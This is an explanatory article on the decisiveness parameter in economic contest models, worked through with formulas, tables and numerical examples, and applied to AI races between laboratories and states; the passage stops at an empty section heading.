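# The decisiveness parameter in economic contest models of AI rivalry

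## What a contest model is and what decisiveness measures

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend effort they cannot recover, each to raise its own chance of winning a prize or its share of it. Examples include firms lobbying for the same government licence, armies, litigants and candidates for office. Economists describe such rivalries with small mathematical models, and several recent papers apply these models to companies and states competing to build the most capable AI systems. Their results depend heavily on a single number, decisiveness, which sets how strongly a lead in effort raises the probability of winning.

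### The parts of the model

A contest model could describe two states, A and B, that both want to be first to build an AI system far ahead of anything the other has. Each decides how much to spend on the attempt, and the loser does not get its spending back, unlike a buyer who misses out on an ordinary purchase. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) defines a contest as a situation in which rivals "exert irreversible effort for a chance to obtain a prize".

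The model represents the prize by the stakes, V, which are the value of winning minus the value of losing. Suppose A values winning at 120 and losing at 20, in the same units as its costs. A gets at least 20 either way, so only the other 100, which is V, gives it a reason to try harder. If A spends x and wins with probability p, its expected payoff is 20 + 100p − x.

Effort is the vaguest part of a contest model, and a modeller has to define it before the model's numbers mean much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models competing AI laboratories, defines effort as the share of a laboratory's computing power used to make its systems more capable. Effort could also be research staff or money. For two states, it could be weapons, which *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) treats as inputs of conflict, with wins and losses as the output.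 Effort could also include sabotage. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer remarked that one can win a race by running faster or by tripping up the opponent, and a contest model can describe either.

AI research doesn't fit neatly into a contest model as a form of effort. In an introduction to a later handbook, Garfinkel and Skaperdas define conflict by costly inputs that work against one another and have no positive external effect. Tanks fit this definition fairly well, but research fits it only partly, because the laboratory that comes second still has something useful to sell. Gan avoids this problem by leaving customer services out of what the laboratories compete for, which isolates the incentive to go faster but also makes the race look more wasteful than a real one would be.

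Next comes the contest success function, the formula that turns both sides' efforts into each side's probability of winning. A's chance should rise with A's effort and fall with B's, and if there are no draws the two chances must add up to one. The most common choice is the ratio form. With x for A's effort and y for B's, A wins with probability

$$p_A = \frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m}$$

where m is decisiveness. When m is 1 the formula works like a raffle, in which A's chance equals its share of the tickets: a state that supplies 60 of the 100 units of effort wins 60% of the time.

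A's best choice of effort depends on B's, and B's on A's, so economists look for an equilibrium, a pair of efforts in which each is the best reply to the other. For example, with stakes of 100 and m = 1, A's best reply to B's effort y is √(100y) − y. If B spends 10, A does best to spend about 21.6. B would then do better to raise its spending to about 24.9, to which A's best reply is very nearly 25. The equilibrium is for both to spend 25, because neither can then gain by changing its own effort.

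In this equilibrium, each side spends 25 and wins half the time, the same chance it would have if neither spent anything. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, who analyze a general version of the model, point out that both sides would be better off if they could credibly agree to split the prize and not arm. But the rivals in their model, "like sovereign states", have no higher authority to enforce such an agreement.

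### What the exponent does

The effect of m is easiest to see in the odds. Under the ratio form, A's odds of winning are the ratio of the two efforts raised to the power m. If A makes twice B's effort, its odds are 2 to 1 when m is 1, and 16 to 1 when m is 4. Turned back into probabilities, the formula gives A these chances:

| Decisiveness (m) | A has a 10% lead in effort | A makes twice B's effort |
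|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.2% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 99.9% |

At m = 0.5, a state could double its rival's effort and still lose about two times in five. At m = 10, a state with a 10% lead, which an outside observer might easily miss, wins nearly three times in four. For small leads, each 1% of extra effort adds about m/4 percentage points to the chance of winning, which is a quarter of a point at m = 1 and two and a half points at m = 10. These figures take the efforts as given. A might not be able to get a 10% lead and keep it, because B can work out the same odds and respond.

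As m falls towards zero, effort stops mattering and the contest becomes a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the side with more effort is certain to win, however small its lead. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, noted that Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat amount to this limiting case, because the larger force always wins once one allows for differences in fighting effectiveness. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, in *Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict*, compared behaviour in two games that differ in decisiveness. In the "noisy" game the winner is drawn at random, with odds that depend on relative spending, while in the "decisive" game the bigger spender always wins.

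The parameter m measures how little luck matters, which is probably the most useful way to think about it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report a derivation by Hao Jia in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. This gives the ratio form, with a higher m corresponding to less noise. For example, an AI laboratory with 10% more computing power might still lose because its rival happened to find a better training method. If surprises of that size are common, m is low.

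The value of m also depends on what one counts as effort. What a government buys often affects the outcome of a contest only indirectly. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in a survey written for *The Oxford Handbook of the Economics of Peace and Conflict*, make the chance of winning depend on military capacities, which depend in turn on economic inputs. For AI, this intermediate step can change the odds a lot. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used in research only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. Suppose the race depends on pace, and m is 4 when effort is measured by pace. A state with twice its rival's computing power then has only 1.41 times its rival's pace. Its odds of winning are 4 to 1, or 80%, whereas twice the pace would give it odds of 16 to 1, or 94.1%. Someone who measured effort in computing power would describe the same race with an m of 2.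 Two people can therefore give different values for m while agreeing about the race, so a value for m needs to come with the measure of effort it assumes.

### From lobbying to war, and then to AI

Gordon Tullock introduced the ratio form in a 1980 essay, *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, to describe lobbying. A rent here is a privilege the government can grant, such as a monopoly licence, and rent-seeking is what people spend to get it. Economists who took up Tullock's formula mostly wanted to know how much of the privilege's value the applicants would use up in pursuing it.

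Hirshleifer's 1989 article argued that the formula applies beyond lobbying, to military combat, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and rivalry between siblings, for example. He also compared it with an alternative, the difference form, which depends on the absolute gap between efforts rather than their ratio. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit him with the name "technologies of conflict" for all such functions, and he used a version of it in the title of *The Technology of Conflict as an Economic Activity* (1991). A technology of conflict determines who wins for given amounts of weaponry, much as a factory's technology determines how many cars it produces from given amounts of labour and steel. In a conflict, however, the two sides' inputs work against each other.

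The exponent has gone by several names. Hirshleifer called it the "mass effect parameter" in 1989 and the "decisiveness of conflict" in *The Paradox of Power* (1991). He defined decisiveness most plainly in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), as "the degree to which force preponderance translates into differential success". Garfinkel and Skaperdas prefer "effectiveness". Other contest theorists say "discrimination parameter", and Gan, who uses a logistic formula, says "contest sensitivity".

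Hirshleifer cared about decisiveness because many of his models' results depend on it. In *The Paradox of Power*, the poorer side has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting, so it often gains on the richer side, which pulls further ahead only when decisiveness is high enough. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), he argued that rivals with no authority above them can go on coexisting only if decisiveness is low enough and their incomes stay above what they need to survive. The 2000 paper adds that success makes further success easier, so one side is likely to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low. These are results about models, and real rivalries may not match them.

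People who write about AI picked this up because it fits their subject. If "a lead in AI" replaces Hirshleifer's "force preponderance", his claim about long-run dominance becomes the familiar worry that whoever gets slightly ahead will stay ahead and end up in charge. Anyone who puts that worry into a contest model has to specify how far ahead, in what, and with what chance of winning. Other features of the model also fit AI rivalry between states. Rival states have no common authority to hold them to a promise, they must commit resources before anyone knows who will win, and how fast each wants to go depends on how fast it thinks the other is going.

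Gan's paper, for example, uses a contest to help explain why AI laboratories might race through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule on how much computing power goes into research would stretch it to 69 months. Impatience and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the risk it creates do not fully explain the gap, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest for the commercial prize. One should be careful about treating this as evidence about decisiveness, because Gan chose the contest sensitivity that would make the model's laboratories race at the speed the scenario assumes, rather than measuring it.

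A lead also matters for agreements to slow down. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm learns of its rival's new capabilities only after a lag. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. That temptation must also depend on what a lead is worth, which depends largely on decisiveness.

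### What "decisive" might mean

People arguing about AI often use "decisive" more loosely than economists do. Someone who says that a small AI lead would be decisive may mean it in the sense of m, that a small advantage in effort greatly raises the chance of winning. A state with 10% more computing power would then very probably win the race. They may instead mean that the winner takes everything, in which case the race could settle who runs the world afterwards even if it were won largely by luck. Or they may mean that attack beats defence, so that a state could disable a rival of roughly equal strength by having slightly better cyberweapons, or just by being willing to use them first.

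Formal models already separate the advantage a winner gains from the chance of winning, even when their vocabulary does not. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses "a decisive technological advantage" to describe what a state has once it has won the AI race. A different parameter represents the chance that a state wins after being first to break an agreement. That chance might be close to 0.5 if the other side detects violations quickly, so a state can gain a decisive advantage from a race that either side was about equally likely to win.

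The two-country model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the same separation with three symbols: Δ for the frontrunner's lead in capability, σ for technological uncertainty, and W for the size of the winner's advantage. If both countries pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). With a lead of 0.1, the frontrunner wins about 73% of the time when σ is 0.1 and about 52% when σ is 1. W, which can be anything from 0 to 1, determines how much worse off the loser is and does not affect these probabilities.

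Garfinkel and Skaperdas represent a built-in advantage for attack or defence with another term, φ, the probability that the favoured side wins when both sides make equal effort. A defender behind good fortifications may have this advantage at any value of m.

These quantities can move independently, so evidence about one does not support a prediction that depends on another. Proof that the first state to build some system would dominate all others, for example, would not show whether a 10% lead in computing power makes a state likely to be first. Assessing a prediction about AI rivalry, whether of heavy arming, a reckless race or a war, therefore requires identifying which sense of "decisive" it depends on: that a small lead in effort greatly raises the chance of winning, that the winner takes everything, or that attack beats defence.

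## Choosing the formula that turns effort into winning

A modeller who picks the ratio form has already assumed something about the rivalry: that doubling both sides' efforts changes nobody's chances. In Hirshleifer's alternative, the difference form, A wins with probability

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(y - x)}}$$

where k is decisiveness. Only the gap between the efforts matters here, as a few cases show:

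| B's effort | A's effort | A's chance, ratio form (m = 1) | A's chance, difference form (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 52.4% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 110 | 52.4% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 101 | 50.2% | 52.5% |

At any scale, a 10% lead has the same value in the ratio form, and a one-unit lead has the same value in the difference form. The two formulas are hard to tell apart when efforts are around 10. When efforts are around 100, a 10% lead is about ten units, so it is worth much more in the difference form than in the ratio form.

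### Hirshleifer's case for the difference form

Hirshleifer objected to the ratio form mainly because of what it implies about spending nothing. A side that spends nothing is certain to lose if its rival spends anything. If neither side spends anything, the smallest expenditure raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so peace can never be an equilibrium, and neither can surrender. Yet countries do sometimes surrender or leave each other alone.

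In the difference form, a side that spends nothing still has some chance of winning. Against a rival that spends 100, it wins 1.8% of the time when k is 0.04 and 11.9% when k is 0.02. Hirshleifer showed that with stakes of 100 and k = 0.04, neither side gains by being the first to arm. In his example of surrender, one side has stakes of 400 and the other 100. The side with the larger stakes spends about 66, while the other spends nothing and still has a 6.7% chance of winning.

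This argument is probably weaker for a technology race than for a war. Part of Hirshleifer's reasoning was that a victor has difficulty finding and seizing everything the loser has. But a modeller can count whatever the loser keeps as part of the value of losing, which lowers the stakes without changing each side's probability of winning. A country that does no AI research has almost no chance of winning the race, even though it might keep most of its wealth after a rival wins.

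Hirshleifer's other argument was about where extra effort adds most to a side's success. In the difference form, this always happens at parity, as a side goes from slightly behind to slightly ahead. In the ratio form with m = 3, it happens when a side's effort is 79% of its rival's, and with m at 1 or below, the very first units of effort add the most. Hirshleifer thought parity was right for battles, and cited Trevor Dupuy's curves for fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which are steepest close to parity. Dupuy attributed the small gap to the German army's greater effectiveness per unit.

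Economists also choose between the formulas partly for convenience. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, they use the difference form less because, with it, several standard models have no equilibrium in which each side settles on a definite level of effort. For a similar reason, people who use the ratio form often assume that m is at most 1. When a paper on AI makes this assumption, that alone is not evidence that AI contests are noisy.

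### The axioms

Economists can also defend a formula by listing properties a contest should have and proving that only that formula has them. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) does this for both forms. Under its key axiom, independence from irrelevant alternatives, the outcome between any two contestants depends only on their own efforts. Together with basic requirements, such as that more effort always helps, this axiom leads to an additive form. In this form, a function f turns each contestant's effort into a score, and each contestant's chance of winning is their share of the total score.

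One more axiom determines the form of f. If multiplying everyone's effort by the same number must leave the chances of winning unchanged, f(x) is x to the power m, which gives the ratio form. If adding the same amount to everyone's effort must leave those chances unchanged, f(x) is e to the power kx, which gives the difference form.

Independence from irrelevant alternatives may fail in AI. Suppose laboratories A and B bet on the same training method while C bets on another. If B drops out, most of B's chance of winning should pass to A, because A would then win nearly every time the shared method works. The axiom instead requires A's and C's chances to rise in proportion to what they were before.

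The axioms also determine less about the formula when only two countries compete. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* points out that proofs of this kind work only for three or more contestants, and that the contest theorist Blavatskyy found counterexamples for two. With two rivals, scale invariance still means that only the ratio of efforts matters, but the odds need not be a power of that ratio. A modeller also does not have to choose between the two kinds of invariance. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterizes a family of formulas that satisfy a mixture of the two, with both of Skaperdas's forms as special cases.

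### What each form assumes about luck

A more practical way to choose is to consider whether luck multiplies effort or adds to it. In Jia's derivation of the ratio form, luck multiplies effort and the better performance wins. If luck adds to effort instead, the same setup gives the difference form.

In the difference form, A's performance is x + ε, where ε is random luck. If ε follows the extreme-value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the difference form gives A's exact chance of performing better. If ε is normally distributed instead, the result is a very similar curve called the probit, which economists of conflict rarely use because it has no simple formula.

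In the ratio form, A's performance is xθ, or effort multiplied by luck. Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, showed that the ratio form results when θ follows what he calls the inverse exponential distribution. Taking logarithms connects this derivation to that of the difference form. The logarithm of xθ is ln x + ln θ, so luck that multiplies effort adds to the logarithm of effort, and the logarithm of Jia's θ has an extreme-value distribution. The ratio form is therefore the difference form applied to the logarithm of effort, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) also note in *Contest functions*.

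As with m, a higher k means less noise. In the ratio form, the standard deviation of ln θ is about 1.28/m. At m = 1, one standard deviation of luck multiplies a side's performance by about 3.6. At m = 4 it adds about 38%, and at m = 10 about 14%. In the difference form, the standard deviation of luck is about 1.28/k in units of effort, which is 12.8 units when k is 0.1. This explains the table at the start of the section, because 12.8 units is much larger than the gap between efforts of 10 and 11 but only slightly larger than the gap between 100 and 110.

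The choice between the ratio and difference forms depends mostly on whether the effect of luck grows with effort. If a laboratory discovers a better training method by chance, all of its computing power becomes more productive, so a large laboratory gains more than a small one would. That favours the ratio form. The difference form better describes shocks of a fixed size, such as the loss of one shipment of chips.

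A more specific argument for the ratio form applies to research contests. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which firms pay for research trials, each trial produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea wins. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of the trials, as in the ratio form with m = 1. The model assumes that trials are independent, but AI experiments usually build on earlier ones. If a laboratory's hundredth experiment is better because of the previous 99, the larger programme's chance of winning should exceed its share of the experiments.

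### Why growth in AI inputs makes the choice matter

The choice between the two formulas matters because the level of AI inputs changes over time. Gan, for example, assumes that a laboratory's installed computing power doubles every six months. If efforts stayed at roughly the same level, either formula could fit.

Suppose two states have 10 and 11 units of computing power and both double every six months, so the leader stays 10% ahead. In the ratio form with m = 1, the leader's chance of winning stays at 52.4%. In the difference form with k = 0.1, it rises from 52.5% at the start to 59.9% after a year, 83.2% after two years and 99.8% after three, even though the proportional lead has not changed. A modeller could prevent this by halving k every six months, but that amounts to assuming that luck grows in step with effort, as the ratio form does.

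The difference form works better when the measure of effort doesn't grow multiplicatively. Gan applies a logistic formula to the dates at which laboratories reach a goal, with a contest sensitivity of about 0.075 per month. Under the standard version of that formula, a laboratory that arrives six months before a given rival has odds of about 1.57 to 1 of beating it, or a 61% chance. A month stays the same length however fast computing power grows, so the drift in the example with 10 and 11 units does not arise.

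*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* applies the difference form to a capability gap that combines computing power, research progress and GDP. This index has no natural unit. If every score were multiplied by ten, the noise parameter σ would also have to be ten times larger to give the same odds. The paper maps its results at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, which are meaningful only relative to the scale of its own index.

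### Why values of m and k are not comparable

A decisiveness value from one form shouldn't be used in the other, because their units differ. The ratio form's m is a pure number, so it stays the same when a modeller switches from billions of dollars to millions, as the ratio of efforts doesn't change. The difference form's k is a rate per unit of effort, so a k of 0.1 per billion dollars becomes 0.0001 per million.

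The two parameters are easy to confuse because Hirshleifer used one name for both, and Jia and colleagues use the Greek letter μ for both. Someone who reads that μ is 0.1 in one study and 1 in another could conclude that the second contest is ten times as decisive, when both studies might describe the same contest.

A value of m in the ratio form matches a value of k in the difference form only at a particular level of effort. When both sides' efforts are about E, the two formulas give almost the same chance of winning for small leads if m = kE. A k of 0.1 is equivalent to an m of about 1 when efforts are around 10, and to an m of about 10 when they are around 100. For example, if one side's effort is 110 and the other's is 100, the leader's chance of winning is 72.2% in the ratio form with m = 10 and 73.1% in the difference form with k = 0.1.

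If the difference form uses the logarithm of effort, k converts exactly to m. With natural logarithms, the two are equal. People who discuss computing power often count in factors of ten, which makes k about 2.3 times m. An estimate of k = 2.3 per factor of ten therefore describes the raffle-like contest with m = 1.

### Favoured sides and head starts

Both forms as given so far are symmetric: equal efforts mean equal chances. The standard way to give A a built-in edge in the ratio form is the side advantage φ, its chance of winning at equal effort:

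$$p_A = \frac{\phi\, x^m}{\phi\, x^m + (1-\phi)\, y^m}$$

At φ = 0.6, A's odds of winning are 1.5 times what they would otherwise be, whatever effort each side makes. The formula alone does not show how φ changes what the rivals do. As Garfinkel and Skaperdas report, Clark and Riis supplied the axioms for this version in 1998, and Grossman and Kim used it to distinguish offence from defence. Jia derived it from noise by letting the two sides' luck follow different distributions.

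A head start is a different kind of edge. It works like raffle tickets that a side holds before it buys any. With head starts b for each side, the formula becomes

$$p_A = \frac{b_A + x^m}{b_A + b_B + x^m + y^m}$$

*Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* gives axioms for a general version of this formula. The axioms can't include ordinary scale invariance, because doubling everyone's effort doesn't double their head starts. The paper instead applies scale invariance only to the part of a contestant's influence that comes from effort.

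The next table shows A's chance of winning when both sides spend the same amount, for a highly decisive contest with no built-in edge, a contest with a side advantage, and a contest in which A has a head start of 50. The last two have m = 1.

| Both sides spend | m = 10, no edge | φ = 0.6 | A has a head start of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 85.7% |
| 100 | 50% | 60% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 60% | 51.2% |

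In the ratio form, a head start matters less as spending grows, but a side advantage matters just as much. In the difference form, the two are the same thing, because adding a fixed amount to A's effort multiplies A's odds by a constant. For AI, a head start might be an existing stock of data, customers or trained models. Whether such a stock counts as a head start or as earlier effort depends on when the modeller sets the start of the contest.

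An observer can easily mistake a head start for high decisiveness and make badly wrong predictions as a result. Suppose A has the head start of 50 and spends 11 while B spends 10. A wins 85.9% of the time. An observer who sees only the spending would conclude that a 10% lead is enough to win six times in seven, which requires an m of about 19 in the plain ratio form. That observer would advise B to spend 12.1, expecting a 10% lead to give B the same 86% chance. In fact B's chance would rise only from 14.1% to 16.6%, because effort matters very little next to a head start of 50.

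### Leaving room for a stalemate

In every formula so far, the two sides' chances add up to one, so one side always wins. Many modellers assume this without comment, although a technology race could easily end with no winner. Rivals might reach the same capability at about the same time, or neither might ever develop the technology.

The simplest remedy is to add a constant s to the bottom of the ratio form:

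$$p_A = \frac{x^m}{s + x^m + y^m}$$

The probability of a draw is then s divided by the same total. Jia and colleagues suggest thinking of s as the score of a third contestant, Nature, whose effort is fixed. If m is 1, s is 10 and both sides spend 10, each side wins a third of contests and the remaining third end in a draw. If both spend 100, draws fall to 4.8%.

Jia's *Contests with the Probability of a Draw* derives draws from noise instead. A side wins only if its measured performance beats its rival's by more than a threshold. With m = 1 and a rule that the winner perform at least twice as well as the loser, A's chance of winning is x/(x + 2y). Equal efforts then give a one-third chance of a draw, whether both sides spend 10 or 10,000. This difference matters for AI because growth in spending makes stalemate disappear with a constant s but not with a threshold.

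In some contests, the best performer wins only by meeting a minimum standard. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) studies such contests. One of its examples is the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a 142-mile race for driverless cars that no one won because the best vehicle covered only 7.32 miles. In the paper, the organizer sets the standard to get the most effort out of the contestants, whereas in a race to build a new kind of AI, the standard would depend on how hard the technology is to build.

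*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But its model has three outcomes for a country (a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe), and a higher σ only moves the contest closer to a coin toss over who wins. Doubt about whether the technology is possible ought to lower both countries' chances of winning. A model with draws would do that, but it would also need a value for a draw, since the stakes V compare only winning with losing.

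Draws and head starts are closely related. In the head-start formula, one can treat the sum of the two head starts as s. Effort then either produces a winner or leaves the contest undecided, in which case each contestant's chance of getting the prize is proportional to its head start. An AI race might work like this if the company with the most customers keeps the market whenever nobody makes a breakthrough.

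### When the higher effort always wins

When m is infinite, the side with more effort always wins, and equal efforts give each side an even chance. Economists call this limit the all-pay auction, because the highest bidder takes the prize and every bidder pays. The difference form approaches the same rule as k grows or as σ falls to zero. The choice between the forms then makes no difference, because the outcome depends only on which side exerts more effort, not on the scale of the efforts or the size of the gap.

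Economists have used the all-pay auction to model lobbying, patent races and political campaigns. It is a reasonable approximation of the ratio form even when m is finite. At m = 50, the ratio form gives a side with a 10% lead in effort a 99.2% chance of winning. But in the all-pay auction, a tiny change in effort can move a side from certain defeat to certain victory. This jump changes how rivals choose their efforts, so results for moderate m don't automatically carry over.

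### Contests on many fronts

All of these formulas reduce each side's effort to one number. When rivals compete in chips, algorithms, talent and cyberdefence at once, a modeller might prefer a Colonel Blotto game. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces this game to work by Émile Borel in 1921. Two players divide fixed budgets among several fronts. Whoever commits more to a front wins it, and each player's payoff is the total value of the fronts it wins.

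Although every front is an all-pay contest, the side with the larger budget can lose overall. Suppose A has 110 units, B has 100, and there are three equally valuable fronts. If A divides its budget evenly, it has about 37 units on each front. B can then abandon one front, put 50 units on each of the others and win two out of three. A would do better to anticipate this and move its units, but B could anticipate that too, so good play generally requires both sides to randomize. Someone who recorded only total budgets and overall winners would see a noisy contest and infer a low m, even though no front involves any luck.

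The Blotto game is narrower in scope than the contest models because its budgets are fixed. It describes where rivals put their effort, but not how much effort they choose to make. Paarporn and Marden also discuss versions that replace the winner-take-all rule on each front with a softer contest success function. A modeller who uses one of these versions has to choose a formula and a value of decisiveness for every front.

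## Separating decisiveness from the size of the prize and the advantage of attacking

Economists interpret the output of a contest success function either as A's chance of winning the whole prize or as the share of the prize that A receives. Hirshleifer allowed both readings in his 1989 article, and in many models the choice makes no difference to how the rivals behave. But it does change what the decisiveness parameter, m, appears to measure, which is how little luck matters if the output is a chance and how unequally the rivals divide the prize if it is a share. This inequality is easy to confuse with how much a winner gains and, in a war, with how hard it is to hold ground against a stronger enemy.

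### A chance of the whole prize or a share of it

Suppose two AI companies compete for a market worth 100, m is 1, and A supplies 60 of the 100 units of effort. If the winner takes the whole market, A has a 60% chance of getting 100 and a 40% chance of getting nothing. If the companies divide the market in proportion to effort, A gets 60 for certain. If both companies are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoffs, A values both arrangements at 60 minus what it spent. The two arrangements are equally valuable to each company for any pair of efforts, so they lead to the same best replies and the same equilibrium.

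Garfinkel and Skaperdas note this equivalence in their own model but add that the actual outcomes can still be very different. If two companies make equal efforts, a division gives each half the market, while a lottery gives one company all of it and the other nothing. Paarporn and Marden list the two versions as separate functions for this reason. They recommend the lottery for electronic warfare, where spending more on protection against jamming makes it more likely to work, but in any one engagement it either works or fails.

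Prize concentration is an assumption that a modeller can specify separately from m, although m looks like a measure of it under the shares reading. With m at 10, a company with a 10% lead in effort gets 72.2% of the market, and an observer would probably say that the winner takes most of it. With m at 1, the same lead gets the company 52.4%. If the total gains are 100 and the winner takes all of them, the stakes V are also 100. If the winner gets 75 and the loser 25, the total is the same but the stakes are only 50.

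Lower concentration can look almost exactly like lower decisiveness. The next table shows the average percentage of the total gains that A gets when the winner takes everything and m is 0.5, and when the winner gets three-quarters and m is 1.

| A's effort relative to B's | Winner takes all, m = 0.5 | Winner gets three-quarters, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| 2 times | 58.6% | 58.3% |
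| 10 times | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| 100 times | 90.9% | 74.5% |

Average gains can't distinguish these contests when the rivals are closely matched, which is the case people worry about most with AI. The averages differ noticeably only when one side is far ahead, because the loser in the second contest always keeps a quarter of the prize. Individual outcomes make the contests easier to tell apart. If the runner-up in each market regularly keeps a quarter of the business, the prize is not fully concentrated, whatever m is.

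### Decisiveness as a measure of defence

It is also easy to mistake m for a measure of how well attack works, because low decisiveness and strong defence are both thought to help rivals coexist. Hirshleifer's condition for coexistence under anarchy was a low enough m, which he described as "strongly diminishing returns to fighting effort". Many scholars of international politics similarly believe that states are less likely to fight when conquest is hard.

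*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) describes a military interpretation of the exponent m, in which conventional war has a "rich-rewarding" success function and guerrilla war a "poor-rewarding" one. The labels reflect how much the exponent favors the side that exerts more effort. A side with 20 of the 100 units of effort wins a third of the time if m is 0.5, but one time in 17 if m is 2.

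A guerrilla force might also do better than its resources suggest because it has a side advantage, such as knowing the terrain or having the support of the local population. With m at 1 and φ at two-thirds in its favour, a force with 20 of the 100 units again wins a third of the time. The two explanations lead to different results if the guerrillas become the larger force, because low decisiveness helps whichever side is weaker, while a side advantage stays with the same side as its strength changes. With 80 units against the government's 20, the guerrillas would win two-thirds of the time if m were 0.5 and they had no side advantage, but 88.9% of the time if m were 1 and they had the side advantage.

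The two world wars are the obvious test of the military interpretation of m. On the western front in the First World War, trenches and machine guns let defenders hold out against much larger attacking forces. Early in the Second, tanks and aircraft let attackers concentrate their forces and break through quickly. One might describe the first war as having low m and the second as having high m.

If the formula gives the chance of winning, the description of the first war doesn't work. An attacker with three times the defender's effort wins 75% of the time when m is 1, 63.4% when m is 0.5 and 52.7% when m is 0.1. Lowering m brings the odds closer to even but never makes the larger force more likely to lose. If attackers with a three-to-one superiority failed four times out of five, a modeller would have to explain it by giving the defender an advantage. With m at 1, the defender's φ would have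 to be about 0.92.

The description works better if the output is a share, such as the share of disputed territory that each side holds. An m close to zero then means that each side holds about half of the territory, almost regardless of its forces, so the front hardly moves. This is a reasonable picture of a war in which both sides find it easy to defend and hard to attack. The military reading of m therefore depends on treating the output as a share, and applying it to a race that one side wins outright gives the wrong answer about who is likely to win.

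In the 1989 article, Hirshleifer handled protection through the choice of formula instead. He expected the ratio form to suit a battlefield without special features, where both sides have full information and their weapons stay effective, and the difference form to suit wars with sanctuaries and refuges. A refuge could also lower the stakes in a model by letting the losing side keep some of its wealth, or give that side an advantage by making attacks on it more likely to fail. A protected data centre could have either effect for a state in an AI conflict, and a model that records only "strong defence" would not distinguish between them.

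### What each side spends

The difference between these quantities matters because they have different effects on spending. The equilibrium is fairly easy to derive. In the ratio form with a side advantage, if A has spent x and its chance of winning is p, one more unit of effort raises that chance by mp(1 − p)/x. Each unit costs A one unit, so A keeps adding effort until the extra chance, multiplied by the stakes, is worth exactly one:

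$$\frac{m\,p(1-p)}{x}\,V = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = m\,p(1-p)\,V$$

B's chance of winning is 1 − p, so the same calculation gives B exactly the same effort. This is slightly surprising, because one might expect the side with the advantage to relax or the other side to try harder. When both sides make the same effort, A's chance of winning is φ by definition. Each side therefore spends

$$x = y = m\,\phi(1-\phi)\,V$$

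With no side advantage, this becomes mV/4, which is the result Garfinkel and Skaperdas get for their symmetric contest.

The formula holds only if the disadvantaged side would at least break even by spending this much, because that side could otherwise spend nothing and get nothing. If A has the advantage, B breaks even when m is 1/φ. The formula therefore holds up to an m of 2 when neither side has an advantage, but only up to about 1.43 when φ is 0.7.

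The following cases start from a contest with m = 1, V = 100 and φ = 0.5, and change one quantity at a time. The value of losing is zero in every case. Dissipation is the share of the stakes that the two sides together spend.

| Case | Each side spends | A nets | B nets | Dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| m doubles to 2 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| V doubles to 200 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
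| φ rises to 0.7 | 21 | 49 | 9 | 42% |

Doubling either decisiveness or the stakes makes each side spend 50. A government that sees its rival's spending on AI double can't tell from that alone whether the rival thinks small leads have become more important or winning has become more valuable. The rival might also think both have increased, since an m of 1.25 and stakes of 160 also produce spending of 50.

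When m doubles, each side spends everything it could expect to gain, but when the value of winning doubles, each side spends more and is still better off than before.

Stakes can also rise because losing gets worse, which leaves the rivals worse off. Suppose winning is still worth 100, but the loser now suffers a loss of 100 instead of getting nothing. The stakes are again 200 and each side again spends 50. But the average of winning and losing is now zero, so after spending 50 each side ends up at −50. This is probably the more relevant case for people who fear that a rival state would use advanced AI against them. Models of technology races represent part of that fear through enmity, which is how much a state loses when its rival succeeds safely instead of itself. V measures only the gap between winning and losing, so knowing V isn't enough to tell whether a contest leaves the rivals better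 or worse off.

A side advantage lowers spending, whereas greater decisiveness raises it, because effort changes the odds most when the contest is close. At m = 1, an extra 1% of effort adds 0.25 percentage points to a side's chance of winning in an even contest, but only 0.21 points when φ is 0.7 and 0.09 points when φ is 0.9. The effect is the same whichever side has the advantage, so a φ of 0.3 also leads to spending of 21. If φ were 0.9, each side would spend 9, leaving A with 81 and B with 1 on average.

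Using one number for both decisiveness and the advantage of attacking would therefore be a serious mistake, because it can reverse the prediction about arming. Suppose a new cyberweapon gives one state a large and lasting edge over another. An analyst who recorded this as an increase in m would predict heavier arming on both sides. But if the edge is a side advantage, the contest model predicts that both sides will spend less, the weaker one because more effort would do it little good. The weaker state may still have other reasons to worry, such as a fear that its position will keep getting worse.

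### Evidence that would separate them

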